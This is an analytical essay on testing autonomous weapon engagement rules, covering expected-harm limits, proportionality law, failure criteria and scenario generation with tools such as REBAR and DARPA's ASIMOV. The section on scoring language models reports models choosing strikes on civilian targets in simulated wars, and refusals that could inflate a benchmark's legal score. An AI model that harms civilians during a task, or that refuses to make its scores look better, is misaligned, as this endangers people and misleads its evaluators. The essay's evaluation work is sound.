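Expected harm is an average, and very different dangers can have the same average. In one interception, the wreckage has a 10% chance of killing one person on a road. In another, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting a full grandstand and killing 100. Both come to 0.1 expected deaths, and the airfield rule permits both.

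Fifty interceptions of either kind add up to 5 expected deaths. If the risks are independent, fifty shots over the road have a 99.5% chance of killing at least one person and will typically kill about five. Fifty shots near the grandstand will most likely kill nobody, but they carry a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster with 100 dead. The legal rule does not determine which is worse. A commander who cares about the difference needs a further condition, for example that the gun never fires if the chance of ten or more deaths exceeds one in 100,000.

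Errors in small probabilities are also harder to notice. Suppose the software underestimates both risks by a factor of ten. Every shot over the road would then kill somebody, and the crew would find out at once. Near the grandstand, the true risk would be 1% per interception, so the crew would still have a 60% chance of completing all fifty without an accident and could infer very little from a clean record.

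The total of 5 also raises a legal question. According to the Red Cross commentary, an attack carried out in a concerted way in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". If fifty drones arrive in one raid and the defence counts as one attack, somebody should compare 5 expected deaths with the advantage of stopping all fifty. The fraction might not change, because the advantage grows too, but it may not grow evenly with each drone stopped. Thirty of the drones might be decoys, or the raid might already have wrecked the runway. The airfield rule is applied to one track at a time, so it cannot account for this.

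Engineers could add a running total of expected deaths that hands control to the commander once it reaches 2 in a night. At 0.1 expected deaths per shot, the gun would reach that limit after 20 interceptions. An enemy who knew about the limit could send 20 cheap decoys over the town before the armed drones, so the total is safer as a warning to the commander than as a cut-off for the gun.

The harm estimate also leaves out anyone aboard a misidentified aircraft. In the first interception, the classifier's score of 0.96 left a 4% chance of error. If that is the chance of a light aircraft with two people aboard, it adds 0.04 × 2, or 0.08 expected deaths, to the 0.04 on the ground, bringing the total to 0.12. The rule permitted the shot, but would have blocked it if the harm estimate had included the chance of misidentification.

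### Whether a machine can apply the test

Zając sets out the most careful argument that an autonomous weapon can comply with the rule. He is writing about ethics but takes the legal wording as his starting point. His argument has five steps:

1. The test has three parts: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive.
2. Different people, or people and software, can carry out these parts separately without making the result less valid.
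3. Software can estimate the harm at least as well as human analysts.
4. People can sometimes assess the advantage, and decide how much harm would be excessive, hours or days before the attack.
5. A program can compare its own estimate with the limit those people set.

A weapon can therefore comply as long as the limit remains valid. Zając does not think a machine can judge what is excessive, because he believes that takes a human understanding of the world. His weapon only applies a judgement that people have already made.

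His defence of the second step is persuasive. Generals already rely on damage estimates from analysts. If a judgement were valid only when the person making it had also calculated the blast, most lawyers and ethicists could not assess any attack, because they can't do that calculation.

On the third step, Zając points out that estimating damage is mostly physics and that armed forces already use software for it. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that an estimate must include indirect effects, since a bomb that cuts a city's power may kill people who can no longer call an ambulance. Zając agrees that those deaths count and replies that power stations and hospitals rarely move, so staff can list them in advance and restrict attacks near them. This works for buildings, but the number of people on a street near the airfield can change in minutes. Many details of military estimation methods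 are also classified, so outsiders cannot check how accurate the methods are.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Zając's easiest case is a weapon that operates where there are no civilians, which he thinks covers almost all targets in the air. The airfield example shows that this is too generous, because whatever the gun shoots down over a town could fall on people below. His next case is a strike on one chosen target, where a commander decides shortly beforehand how much harm is acceptable. That judgement holds only for a limited time, which depends on the target. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as it does today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour.

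The most controversial proposal is a "price tag" for a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths destroying a tank could justify in one sector of the front. Another legal scholar, Marcus Wagner, replies that nobody can know in advance what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając accepts this for judgements made before a war but not for those made a few hours ahead. Artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to reach their targets, and nobody concludes that their users cannot judge proportionality.

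The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając concedes that any exact number, such as 241, would be absurd. But he thinks reasonable people agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in nearly all cases and that killing one usually is not. That agreement is enough to justify a cautious limit near the bottom of the range. It does not help anyone choose between a limit of 5 and a limit of 20, so a commander who wants the higher figure must defend it on other grounds.

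Even a low limit on civilian harm can allow too much harm for a particular target. A weapon that cannot recognize an abandoned tank may kill a bystander to destroy something of little military value. Zając answers that soldiers make this mistake too and that commanders must allow for it when they set the limit.

His argument therefore supports limits that a commander sets for one place and renews often, but not a limit of 0.1 that an engineer wrote into the airfield's software months ago and nobody has looked at since.

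### False precision and context

Dorsey argues that "proportionality cannot be determined in advance using absolute arithmetic values", and that the judgement is deliberately difficult because lives depend on it. She is mainly concerned with software that advises people. A commander can anchor on an early estimate and adjust it only slightly, even when new information should overturn it. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, and those who rely on it for long enough may lose the ability to judge for themselves.

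The airfield's figures support her complaint about precision. If the software has undercounted the people on the road and in the houses by a factor of three, the true expected harm is 0.12 and the shot should not happen, even though the display still shows 0.04. Comparing the limit with the top of a plausible range, such as 0.01 to 0.12, would correct some of this error.

Zając replies that human judgement is no more precise and is often biased. Commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians. A pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may nudge the damage estimate below the limit, but software has no motive to do this. He also compares a coded limit to the formulas that decided who received Covid vaccines first, a decision few people would have preferred to leave to each doctor's intuition. These are good reasons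 to write limits down, but they do not answer Dorsey's point about anchoring, because an operator who sees 0.04 on the screen may still rely on that number without checking the surroundings.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, argues that proportionality depends too heavily on context for any program to judge. It concluded in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that such weapons could not meet legal standards. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it argues that they "would lack the human judgment to weigh proportionality" and that nobody could program them in advance for every situation. It adds in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that they cannot read subtle signs of what people intend.

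Many of these examples come from policing, where a weapon would have to interpret a face or a tone of voice. They matter less for a gun that shoots at drones, but the point about unforeseen situations still applies fully.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not say that a human must perform it. States have not agreed on any such requirement either. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees with Jensen, holding that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements and that the design of any AI system they use must allow them to. Even if Jensen is right about the law, his argument does not establish that any existing system can perform the analysis as well as people, because he claims only that machines may one day do so.

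Zając replies to Human Rights Watch that people do make the judgement, but earlier. Whether that is good enough depends on how much can change between the judgement and the shot. Suppose 400 people gather beside the airfield for a town festival, and a drone is heading for them that would kill 20 people. The software counts the crowd, the expected harm from firing rises to 0.3, and the rule blocks the shot as designed. Haque thinks attackers must also predict the harm that an attack will prevent, and on that view the gun should fire. The airfield rule has no term for the people a shot would save. It passes the decision to an operator, who has less than 20 seconds to notice that firing is expected to prevent more harm than it causes.

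## What counts as a failure

At the festival, the airfield system follows its rule exactly, and the drone may still kill 20 people. Whether that run counts as a failure depends on the failure criterion, the test a computer applies to each finished run to decide whether the system went wrong. Software testers call this test an oracle. Somebody has to write it before a search can start, and the search will find only the kinds of failure the test covers.

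### Four kinds of failure

The airfield system can fail in four ways:

- The software does not carry out the rule. The classifier reports 0.946, the code rounds this up to 0.95, and the gun fires.
- The software carries out the rule on false inputs. A low sun makes a light aircraft look like a drone, the classifier reports 0.96, and the gun fires.
- The software carries out the rule on true inputs and the result is still wrong. The rule permits the shot near the grandstand, although the commander would have refused a 0.1% chance of killing 100 people.
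- The system holds fire when it should act. A hostile drone scores 0.94 with three seconds left, the operator cannot answer in time, and the drone hits a fuel tank.

Holding fire overlaps with the other three failures, because a bug, a bad reading or a badly chosen threshold can each stop the gun from firing. It still needs its own entry, since a criterion applied only to shots will never flag it.

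A simulator makes the cause of a failure fairly easy to find, because the tester knows both what the software reported and what was true. The tester uses a separate program to apply the written rule to the reported values. If the answer differs from what the gun did, the code is wrong. If it matches, the tester applies the rule to the true values. A different answer this time suggests the inputs were wrong. If the answer stays the same and the result is unacceptable, the rule needs changing.

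For the light aircraft, the separate program gives the same output as the gun, which is to fire, when the threat probability is 0.96. When that probability is changed to its true value of zero, the rule holds fire, so the inputs were false. If an engineer then repairs only the classifier, the harm estimate will still ignore the people aboard.

### Decisions and outcomes

On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker named Ahmadi and members of his family. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and 170 Afghans. Officials had intelligence that someone in a Toyota Corolla planned an attack, and they tracked Ahmadi's car for eight hours before the strike. The case is useful here because the official review judged the decision separately from the outcome. It is not evidence about automatic firing, since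 people made every decision.

The Air Force inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, found no violation of the law in the Kabul drone strike after his team interviewed 29 people under oath, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him on the belief that the car was a threat: "it was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect".

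On that account, the Kabul strike was a case of false inputs. CBS News reported that confirmation bias led officials to see the driver's ordinary activity as sinister, so the fault lay in the interpretation. An engagement rule would receive that interpretation as a classifier's label, and a wrong label is a false input even if the video behind it is perfect. But The Intercept (2021) called the evidence that can justify such strikes "razor thin". If that is fair, the rule was also at fault, because its standard for striking was too low. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

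Lawyers judge an attack only by what the attacker could have known beforehand, but a tester with a simulator can judge a shot by the values the software reported, the deaths that followed, or the true expected harm. The simulator calculates the true expected harm before any wreckage falls, using the real number of people below and the real odds of where the wreckage will land.

Counting deaths confuses bad decisions with bad luck, and engineers would miss a shot with a true expected harm of 0.30 whenever everybody happened to escape. If they judged shots only by the reported values, they would pass a simulation of the Kabul strike every time and never learn that their classifier misreads aid workers. Using true expected harm avoids both problems, though a shot that exceeds the limit on this measure may still have been lawful.

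A strike in Iran shows how hard it can be to say what information was available. On February 28, 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US database still listed the site as a military facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that some staff had expected Maven, the software that helped them process targets, to catch outdated intelligence. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

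This looks like another case of false inputs, but the inputs may also have included a correct warning. CNN's sources said some target records carried warnings that they were out of date and senior commanders approved strikes anyway, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. A UN-backed mission concluded that the strike was indiscriminate and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports.

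Testers of an engagement rule can record the age of every input and count any shot based on data marked as stale as a failure, even when the target turns out to be hostile.

### From a requirement to a score

A pass or fail result alone gives a search little guidance. In the earlier search that ended with a shot at a light aircraft, every run before the last passed, and only the rising probability showed that the search was getting closer. *Hill climbing*, which makes small changes to a scenario and keeps the ones that help, needs a number like that. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) credits the standard way of producing such a number to Fainekos and Pappas in 2006.

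*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. Its score is the lowest value of 120 minus its speed during that time. A car that peaks at 100 scores 20, one that peaks at 115 scores 5, and one that peaks at 125 scores −5 and has broken the requirement.

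The airfield needs a requirement with an "if" in it: if the system fires, true expected harm is at most 0.1. A run meets this when the gun holds fire or when the harm is low enough, and breaks it only when neither is true. The score is therefore the larger of two numbers:

score = larger of (distance from firing) and (0.1 − true harm)

Inside the 20-second line, only the rule's confidence and harm conditions can still stop a shot, so the distance from firing is the larger of (0.95 − confidence) and (reported harm − 0.1). The distance is positive while the gun holds fire and negative when it shoots.

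| Confidence | Reported harm | True harm | Distance from firing | 0.1 − true harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 | +0.02 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The run at 0.97 with a true harm of 0.30 is a failure. The run at 0.93 is a near miss, because the gun did not fire but would have if the classifier's confidence had been slightly higher. A pass-or-fail test would discard the near miss along with thousands of harmless runs, while a search that uses the score will keep it and try variations with a lower sun or a different angle. The computer calculates the score at every moment of the run and keeps the lowest.

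A score of exactly zero doesn't show whether a run failed. For example, the gun fires at a confidence of exactly 0.95, which is a failure if the true harm is 0.30, but the score is 0. Testers have to check such runs directly. The score also measures how close a run is to the line between passing and failing, not how severe a failure is. If the true harm in the failed run were 30 deaths instead of 0.30, the score would still be −0.02, so testers should record the harm separately.

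### Probability and harm on one scale

The calculation compares a probability with a number of deaths, and a difference of 0.02 in one may not matter as much as 0.02 in the other. For example, two runs with a confidence of 0.70, one over an empty field and the other over a road where the true harm would be 0.30, both score 0.25, because the distance from firing is the larger number each time. The score doesn't distinguish the run over the road, which would fail if the classifier were confident enough, from the run over the field, which would also need people below.

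Units make this worse. Suppose a tester counts expected deaths per 1,000 interceptions, so that the limit of 0.1 becomes 100. If the true harm is 40, the harm margin is 60, and the run scores 60 whether the classifier reports 0.70 or 0.94. The gun behaves as before, but the score no longer shows that the second run is closer to a shot. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. In one of their examples, a car whose engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute must be going faster than 20 km/h. The engine's margin runs into the thousands and hides the speed margin, and measuring in revolutions per hour would make the engine's margin 60 times larger.

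An obvious fix is to divide each margin by an amount that engineers consider equally significant, perhaps 0.05 for confidence and 0.1 for harm. The failure at 0.97 then scores −0.4 and the near miss +0.4. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the same runs count as failures whatever divisors are used, and nobody has to decide how much probability a life is worth. The choice of divisors does affect which failures a search finds before its computing time runs out. Scaling also doesn't remove all of the masking, since the two runs at 0.70 now both score 5.

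Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their program picks one part of the requirement to work on in each round, as a gambler tries several slot machines to learn which pays best. It rewards a choice according to how far that part's score fell relative to its earlier scores, so the units cancel. On benchmark models of computer-controlled machinery, none of them weapons, changing the units made almost no difference to the results, and the method outperformed Breach, an established search tool.

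### Failures that the requirement misses

A gun that never fires gets a positive score in every run, so testers also need a requirement that the gun fire when it should. For example, by the time a hostile drone is five seconds away, the gun must have fired at it if the true expected harm of the shot is at most 0.1. This requirement would flag the case of the drone that scored 0.94 and hit the fuel tank.

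This requirement would not flag the festival case. The expected harm of firing there was 0.3, so the requirement allows the gun to hold fire for the same reason that the rule blocked the shot. The grandstand shot also passes, because its expected harm was exactly 0.1. A requirement that copies the rule's limit can expose bad code and false inputs, but it cannot show that the limit is wrong. Testers need requirements from outside the rule to show that. One could be that the gun must fire whenever a shot would cause less expected harm than it prevents. This would flag the festival case, but adopting it means taking Haque's side in a legal dispute. A cap on the chance of ten or more deaths would flag the grandstand shot.

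### Weights that come from the simulation

One may want to merge five or six such requirements into a single figure. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way to do this without asking a person to weigh the measures during the simulation. People approve the ethical measures beforehand, the computer sets the weights from how each measure varies across simulated situations, and people then choose among the surviving options.

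The simplest method has three steps. V(m, r) is the variance of measure r across the situations sampled in scenario m.

1. Divide each variance by the total for that measure: p(m, r) = V(m, r) ÷ Σ V(i, r), adding over all scenarios i.
2. Calculate the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are equal: E(r) = −Σ p(i, r) × ln p(i, r).
3. Divide by the total entropy of all the measures: weight(r) = E(r) ÷ Σ E(j).

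The worked case compares two invented scenarios in which an autonomous weapon faces enemy armour. Its two measures are force protection, which stands for the military advantage of shooting, and proportionality, where a higher value makes a shot more acceptable.

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in scenarios 1 and 2 | 7.0 and 2.5 | 1.0 and 4.0 |
| Shares | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
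| Entropy | 0.576 | 0.500 |
| Weight | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Average value in scenarios 1 and 2 | 15 and 8 | 4 and 10 |

Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4, or 9.94, and scenario 2 scores 8.92, so using the weapon ranks higher under the method in scenario 1, where proportionality is worse. A variant that compares the variances with an expert's expectations gives proportionality a weight of 0.93, which reverses the ranking. The samples came from a probability distribution used in place of a simulator.

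As Akay and colleagues point out, one consequence is that casualties should receive less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then vary little. This makes some sense for choosing between options. If every firing position at the airfield would drop wreckage on a market and kill about 30 people, casualties do not help anyone choose between the positions. But it does not work as a failure criterion, because every one of those shots should count as a failure. That requires a limit on casualties, since a weight can only rank the options and cannot reject them all.

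The formula doesn't follow that principle. Its first step removes the overall size of the variance, so only the split between scenarios matters. Suppose casualties are high in both scenarios, with a variance of 0.01 in each. The shares are equal, the entropy reaches its maximum of 0.693, and casualties get a weight of 0.55 against 0.45 for force protection. Now suppose casualties barely change in one scenario, with a variance of 0.01, and vary widely in the other, with a variance of 100. The formula then gives casualties a weight of about 0.002, although Akay and colleagues say that a contrast like this makes a measure more informative.

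The variant with the expert has a similar flaw. It gives the most weight to measures where the expert's predictions differ from the simulation's results, so if the expert predicted the pattern of casualties perfectly, casualties would get zero weight.

A weighted sum also lets military advantage offset civilian harm. In the worked case, raising force protection in scenario 1 from 15 to 19 would more than make up for proportionality falling from 4 to 0. Akay and colleagues suggest that a weapon could use the method while deciding whether to fire, where this trade-off would matter far more than in a test. They leave measuring proportionality to future work.

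### Scoring language models

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) scored targeting choices directly, but it tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and not engagement rules. Armed forces are considering these models as planning aids. Drinkall ran 30 simulated crises with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries in an air war for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants.

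Drinkall counts strikes on civilian targets, which appear to break the law outright, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful. The two other measures use a fixed number of deaths for each type of civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. One is the average number of deaths over all such strikes, and the other is the number for the worst strike in each run.

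| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with any civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to hit a civilian target at least once. The gap between those two could be chance, and so could the differences in dual-use strikes. Across all three models, the chance of a civilian strike in a given turn rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. This increase is more useful to testers than the differences between models, because a test that stopped early would have missed most of the failures.

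The harm figures are much weaker evidence. Drinkall took them from the three deadliest recorded events for each type of target, and they don't vary with the time of day or the number of people nearby. Strikes on military targets have no harm value, even though the proportionality rule mostly concerns civilians near such targets. A run that causes more deaths can also have a lower average. A run with one strike on a residential area averages 221 deaths per strike, but adding 20 strikes on bridges lowers the average to about 15 while raising the total to 321.

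Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that there is no baseline without human players. The printed instructions tell the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but do not mention the law.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Legal compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations. Three language models judged proportionality by majority vote, using a checklist developed by military lawyers that compares expected military advantage with expected civilian harm. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, so each helped judge its own answers.

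*WARBENCH* reports refusals separately from compliance, so a model could improve its legal score by declining the hard cases. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios. The small models were too slow to be useful. On a gaming laptop, they took about 30 seconds to decide, and the limit was five. Compressing them to run faster still left most decisions late and cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance to 7.5%.

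## Generating the test scenarios

Testers can apply a failure criterion only to the scenarios they run. These scenarios come from experts, a sampling plan or language models that convert written text into simulator files. Every test has a scenario space, the set of situations its parameters allow, and the test cannot find failures outside it.

### Building a scenario space

Engineers build a scenario space by listing what can vary, giving each item a range and ruling out combinations that cannot occur. The ranges limit which failures a test can find. If engineers at an airfield let the number of people beside the runway vary from 0 to 50, because that is what they see on a normal day, no test will include a festival crowd of 400.

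Every new parameter multiplies the number of combinations. The airfield's ten parameters, with five settings each, gave 9,765,625. An eleventh, such as wind, raises the total to almost 49 million. A second aircraft adds four parameters (type, speed, height and heading), which multiplies the original total by 625, to 6.1 billion. At a minute per run, a single computer would need about 11,600 years to test them all. But the engineers can't leave out the second aircraft, because they need two objects to test whether the tracking software swaps their labels.

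Constraints remove impossible scenes, such as a bird flying at 150 metres per second or a low sun in the west at dawn, so that testers don't waste time on failures that could never happen. A constraint that is slightly too strict does more damage than a missing one, because it removes real failures and nothing in the results shows that they are gone. For example, an engineer might reasonably specify that friendly aircraft always answer the identification signal, since they are supposed to, but that would exclude the Tornado shootdown from the scenario space.

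### Scenarios written by experts

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, collects 43 fictional situations in which a military might use lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Of these, 29 come from a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, and 14 from a later conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Military, technical, legal and academic experts helped to write them. The writers started from a list of the kinds of operation that can involve force and then found situations to match, which made them less likely to cover only the situations that come easily to mind.

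One of the scenarios, AIR-302, closely resembles the airfield. A formation of fast, low-flying drones is heading for an Alpha airbase, and nobody can verify how autonomous they are. Eight things can change, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Three of them are:

| | Favourable | Adverse | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to civilians | Few people below | Densely populated area below | Roads and railways with occasional traffic |
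| What the drones carry | Clearly built to strike | No reliable confirmation | Possibly a mix of decoys, reconnaissance and strike drones |
| Electronic interference | Minimal | False or duplicate tracks | Sensors disagree about the number and type of drones |

The other five variables are the reliability of intelligence, the drones' level of autonomy, sensor performance, time pressure and control of the airspace. Eight variables with three versions each give 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations.

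Some of these combinations contradict themselves. For example, the favourable version of intelligence has several sensors confirming that the drones are armed, while the adverse version of what they carry has no reliable confirmation. Excluding every combination that contains both removes 729 and leaves 5,832, but other pairs also contradict each other. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask the person running an exercise to keep the variables consistent. This works for a discussion of a few variants, but thousands of automatic runs need the constraints in code.

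No simulator could run AIR-302 as written. Its narrative gives no speeds, distances or crowd sizes, and the scenarios leave out specific weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement so that each country can add its own. They also contain no legal conclusions. A tester would have to supply the numbers and define what counts as a failure.

The experts mainly contribute questions that an engineer's list of parameters might omit. For AIR-302, they ask whether the whole formation is one military objective or only parts of it are. The airfield rule cannot represent that question because it handles one track at a time. The experts also list confusion between reconnaissance drones and strike drones as a key risk. An engineer who had read AIR-302 would add the drone's payload to the scenario space and would soon find cases where the airfield rule fires over houses to stop a drone carrying only a camera.

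### Planned sampling

Testers can't run every combination in a large space, so they choose a subset systematically, a practice called design of experiments. One common plan includes every pair of settings from different variables at least once. For eight variables with three settings each, a standard table does this in 27 scenarios. Dense population and false radar tracks, for example, would occur together in three of them.

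Testing every pair of conditions is not always enough, since the airfield gun fired at the light aircraft only when three conditions coincided. A plan with 27 scenarios for eight variables omits some combinations of three, which could include a fatal one. Larger plans cover every combination of three but can still miss a failure that needs four conditions.

Latin hypercube sampling narrows the gaps between fixed settings for continuous quantities. It divides each range into as many equal bands as there are scenarios and takes one value from each band. With 100 scenarios and a sun elevation between 0 and 90 degrees, each band is 0.9 degrees wide. If the camera fails only within a two-degree window, about two of the 100 runs will fall inside it. Those runs may still miss the failure if it also depends on a particular aircraft flying a particular heading.

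The advantage of a plan is that testers know exactly what they have covered. It does nothing to correct a poor choice of parameters.

### Scenarios from language models

A language model can draft scenarios much faster than a panel of experts. Developers of self-driving cars tried this early. In 2023, Deng and colleagues described TARGET, a tool that used a language model to translate traffic rules into structured descriptions of scenes. Ordinary software then turned those descriptions into scripts for a driving simulator. The tool's 217 scenarios exposed about 700 rule violations and other problems, probably from fewer than 700 separate faults, since one fault can cause problems in many runs.

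Traffic rules suit this method because most of them specify the situation they govern. A model can work out from a rule about giving way at a junction that the scene needs a junction and a second car. The airfield's limit of 0.1 expected deaths includes no road, market or grandstand, so a model would have to invent the situation as well as describe it.

Later tools extended the approach to drones. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) divides the testing of civil drones among several programs built on language models, which draft the scene, prepare the simulator and analyse the flight. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tests military drones and uses the language model more narrowly, to convert a tester's prose into a simulator file. Other software produces most of the variation.

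That division is useful because scenarios from language models tend to resemble one another. The models tend to produce what is common in their training text. If testers ask for 200 dangerous situations at an airfield, a model might return 150 versions of an airliner in fog, and a request for 200 more would mostly add airliners. Testers can check for this repetition by converting each draft into parameter values and counting the distinct combinations. They can largely avoid it by using a sampling plan to choose the values.

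Translation errors are harder to notice. If a tester asks for bystanders 20 metres from the target and the model puts them 200 metres away, the run will probably pass, and the tester will credit the weapon with sparing people who were never in danger. Somebody has to compare at least a sample of the files with the original text.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited companies and universities to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The agency wanted a system that generates scenarios of increasing difficulty, runs existing weapon software in them and scores the result. It did not want new weapons or control software.

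Contractors had to start from the Pentagon's five principles for military AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and break them down into things that a computer can measure in a simulated mission. They also had to work with software whose intermediate steps they could inspect, because a tester who knows only that a weapon fired cannot tell whether the camera or the rule caused the error.

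DARPA planned two 12-month phases and set targets for the scoring systems, including coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a system can score, and its target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. The repeatability targets were 68% and 95%. In the agency's example, if a system scores 50 nearly identical scenarios and 30 get the same score, repeatability is 60%.

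That example is a poor guide for testing engagement rules. The airfield gun holds fire at a reported probability of 0.949 and fires at 0.951, so two nearly identical scenarios can properly get very different scores. A scoring system that detected this difference would be rated less repeatable. Elsewhere in the same document, the agency defines repeatability as how often the system returns the correct score. That definition avoids the problem but requires someone to know the correct score.

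In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

If the contractors started that month and completed both phases, they would finish around the end of 2026. In January 2026, the programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still described the work in the future tense and gave no results. The material published so far comes from the contractors and includes two quite different scales for an "autonomy readiness level".

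Arkin and colleagues, working with Lockheed Martin, propose a number and an optional letter for each of the five principles. For the responsible principle, 0 means the weapon's proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers exceed that minimum. The letters record abilities the law doesn't require, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm beyond the legal requirement. They calculate the level from the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's design and testing record, and its behaviour in simulation. They scored the first two before any run, but they have published no results for a weapon.

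### From prose to a score in REBAR

The Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness (REBAR) has results. DARPA funded it, and Kitware staff are among its authors. It works in five steps.

1. The team breaks the five principles down into 43 attributes, such as recognising bystanders, then into 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 observations that software can check in a simulator's logs.
2. A tester describes the mission and the scene in ordinary prose. A program called Prose2JSON, which uses a language model, converts this into a simulator file. It understands ranges, so a phrase such as "[1,2] vehicles [20-40] meters away" yields several different scenes.
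3. A second program varies the parameters according to a sampling plan. It can turn one scene into tens of thousands.
4. A constraint solver places the objects within set limits and checks that none overlap. The simulator then runs the drone's own software in the scene and records what it detects and decides.
5. The scoring software marks each observation as a pass or a fail and combines the results.

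Each observation also has a difficulty rating, which depends on the scene and not on the drone. Diller and colleagues illustrate this with a table for recognising vehicles from the air. These are five of its ten columns:

| Difficulty rating | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from solar noon | 0 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 8 |
| Rain level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Fog level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
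| Drone's altitude in metres | 500 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 2,900 | 6,000 |

The difficulty of a scene is the lowest rating among its factors. For example, a scene might have a drone at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2. The altitude and the time of day each rate above 50, the fog rates 30 and the rain rates 20, so the scene's difficulty is 20. Swapping the rain and fog levels also gives 20. Many different scenes therefore share a few difficulty levels.

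Taking the lowest rating is cautious when the drone passes, because its developer can't claim credit for a hard scene if one part of it was easy, but it is misleading when the drone fails. A scene at solar noon in the heaviest rain and fog, from 6,000 metres, still counts as 10, so a failure there would be recorded as a failure in the easiest conditions.

The factors in this table also measure how hard it is to see, not how hard it is to decide. The airfield's festival case could be a hard decision even at noon in perfect weather. Other observations have their own tables, and users can change them, so REBAR could rate crowds or the value of a target. But teams that use different tables cannot compare their scores.

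### A drone that marked targets near bystanders

The team tried REBAR on a small four-rotor drone with a simple task. The drone flies to an area where intelligence places a target, such as a mobile radar, sweeps back and forth until it finds the target, and then marks it. The team generated 215 configurations across 12 difficulty levels, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present, and how near they were.

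The drone recognised enemy vehicles, civilians and other objects well at various levels of difficulty, and it usually completed its mission. It was also supposed to refrain from marking a target when bystanders were near, but it often marked the target anyway, even in scenes with low difficulty ratings. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

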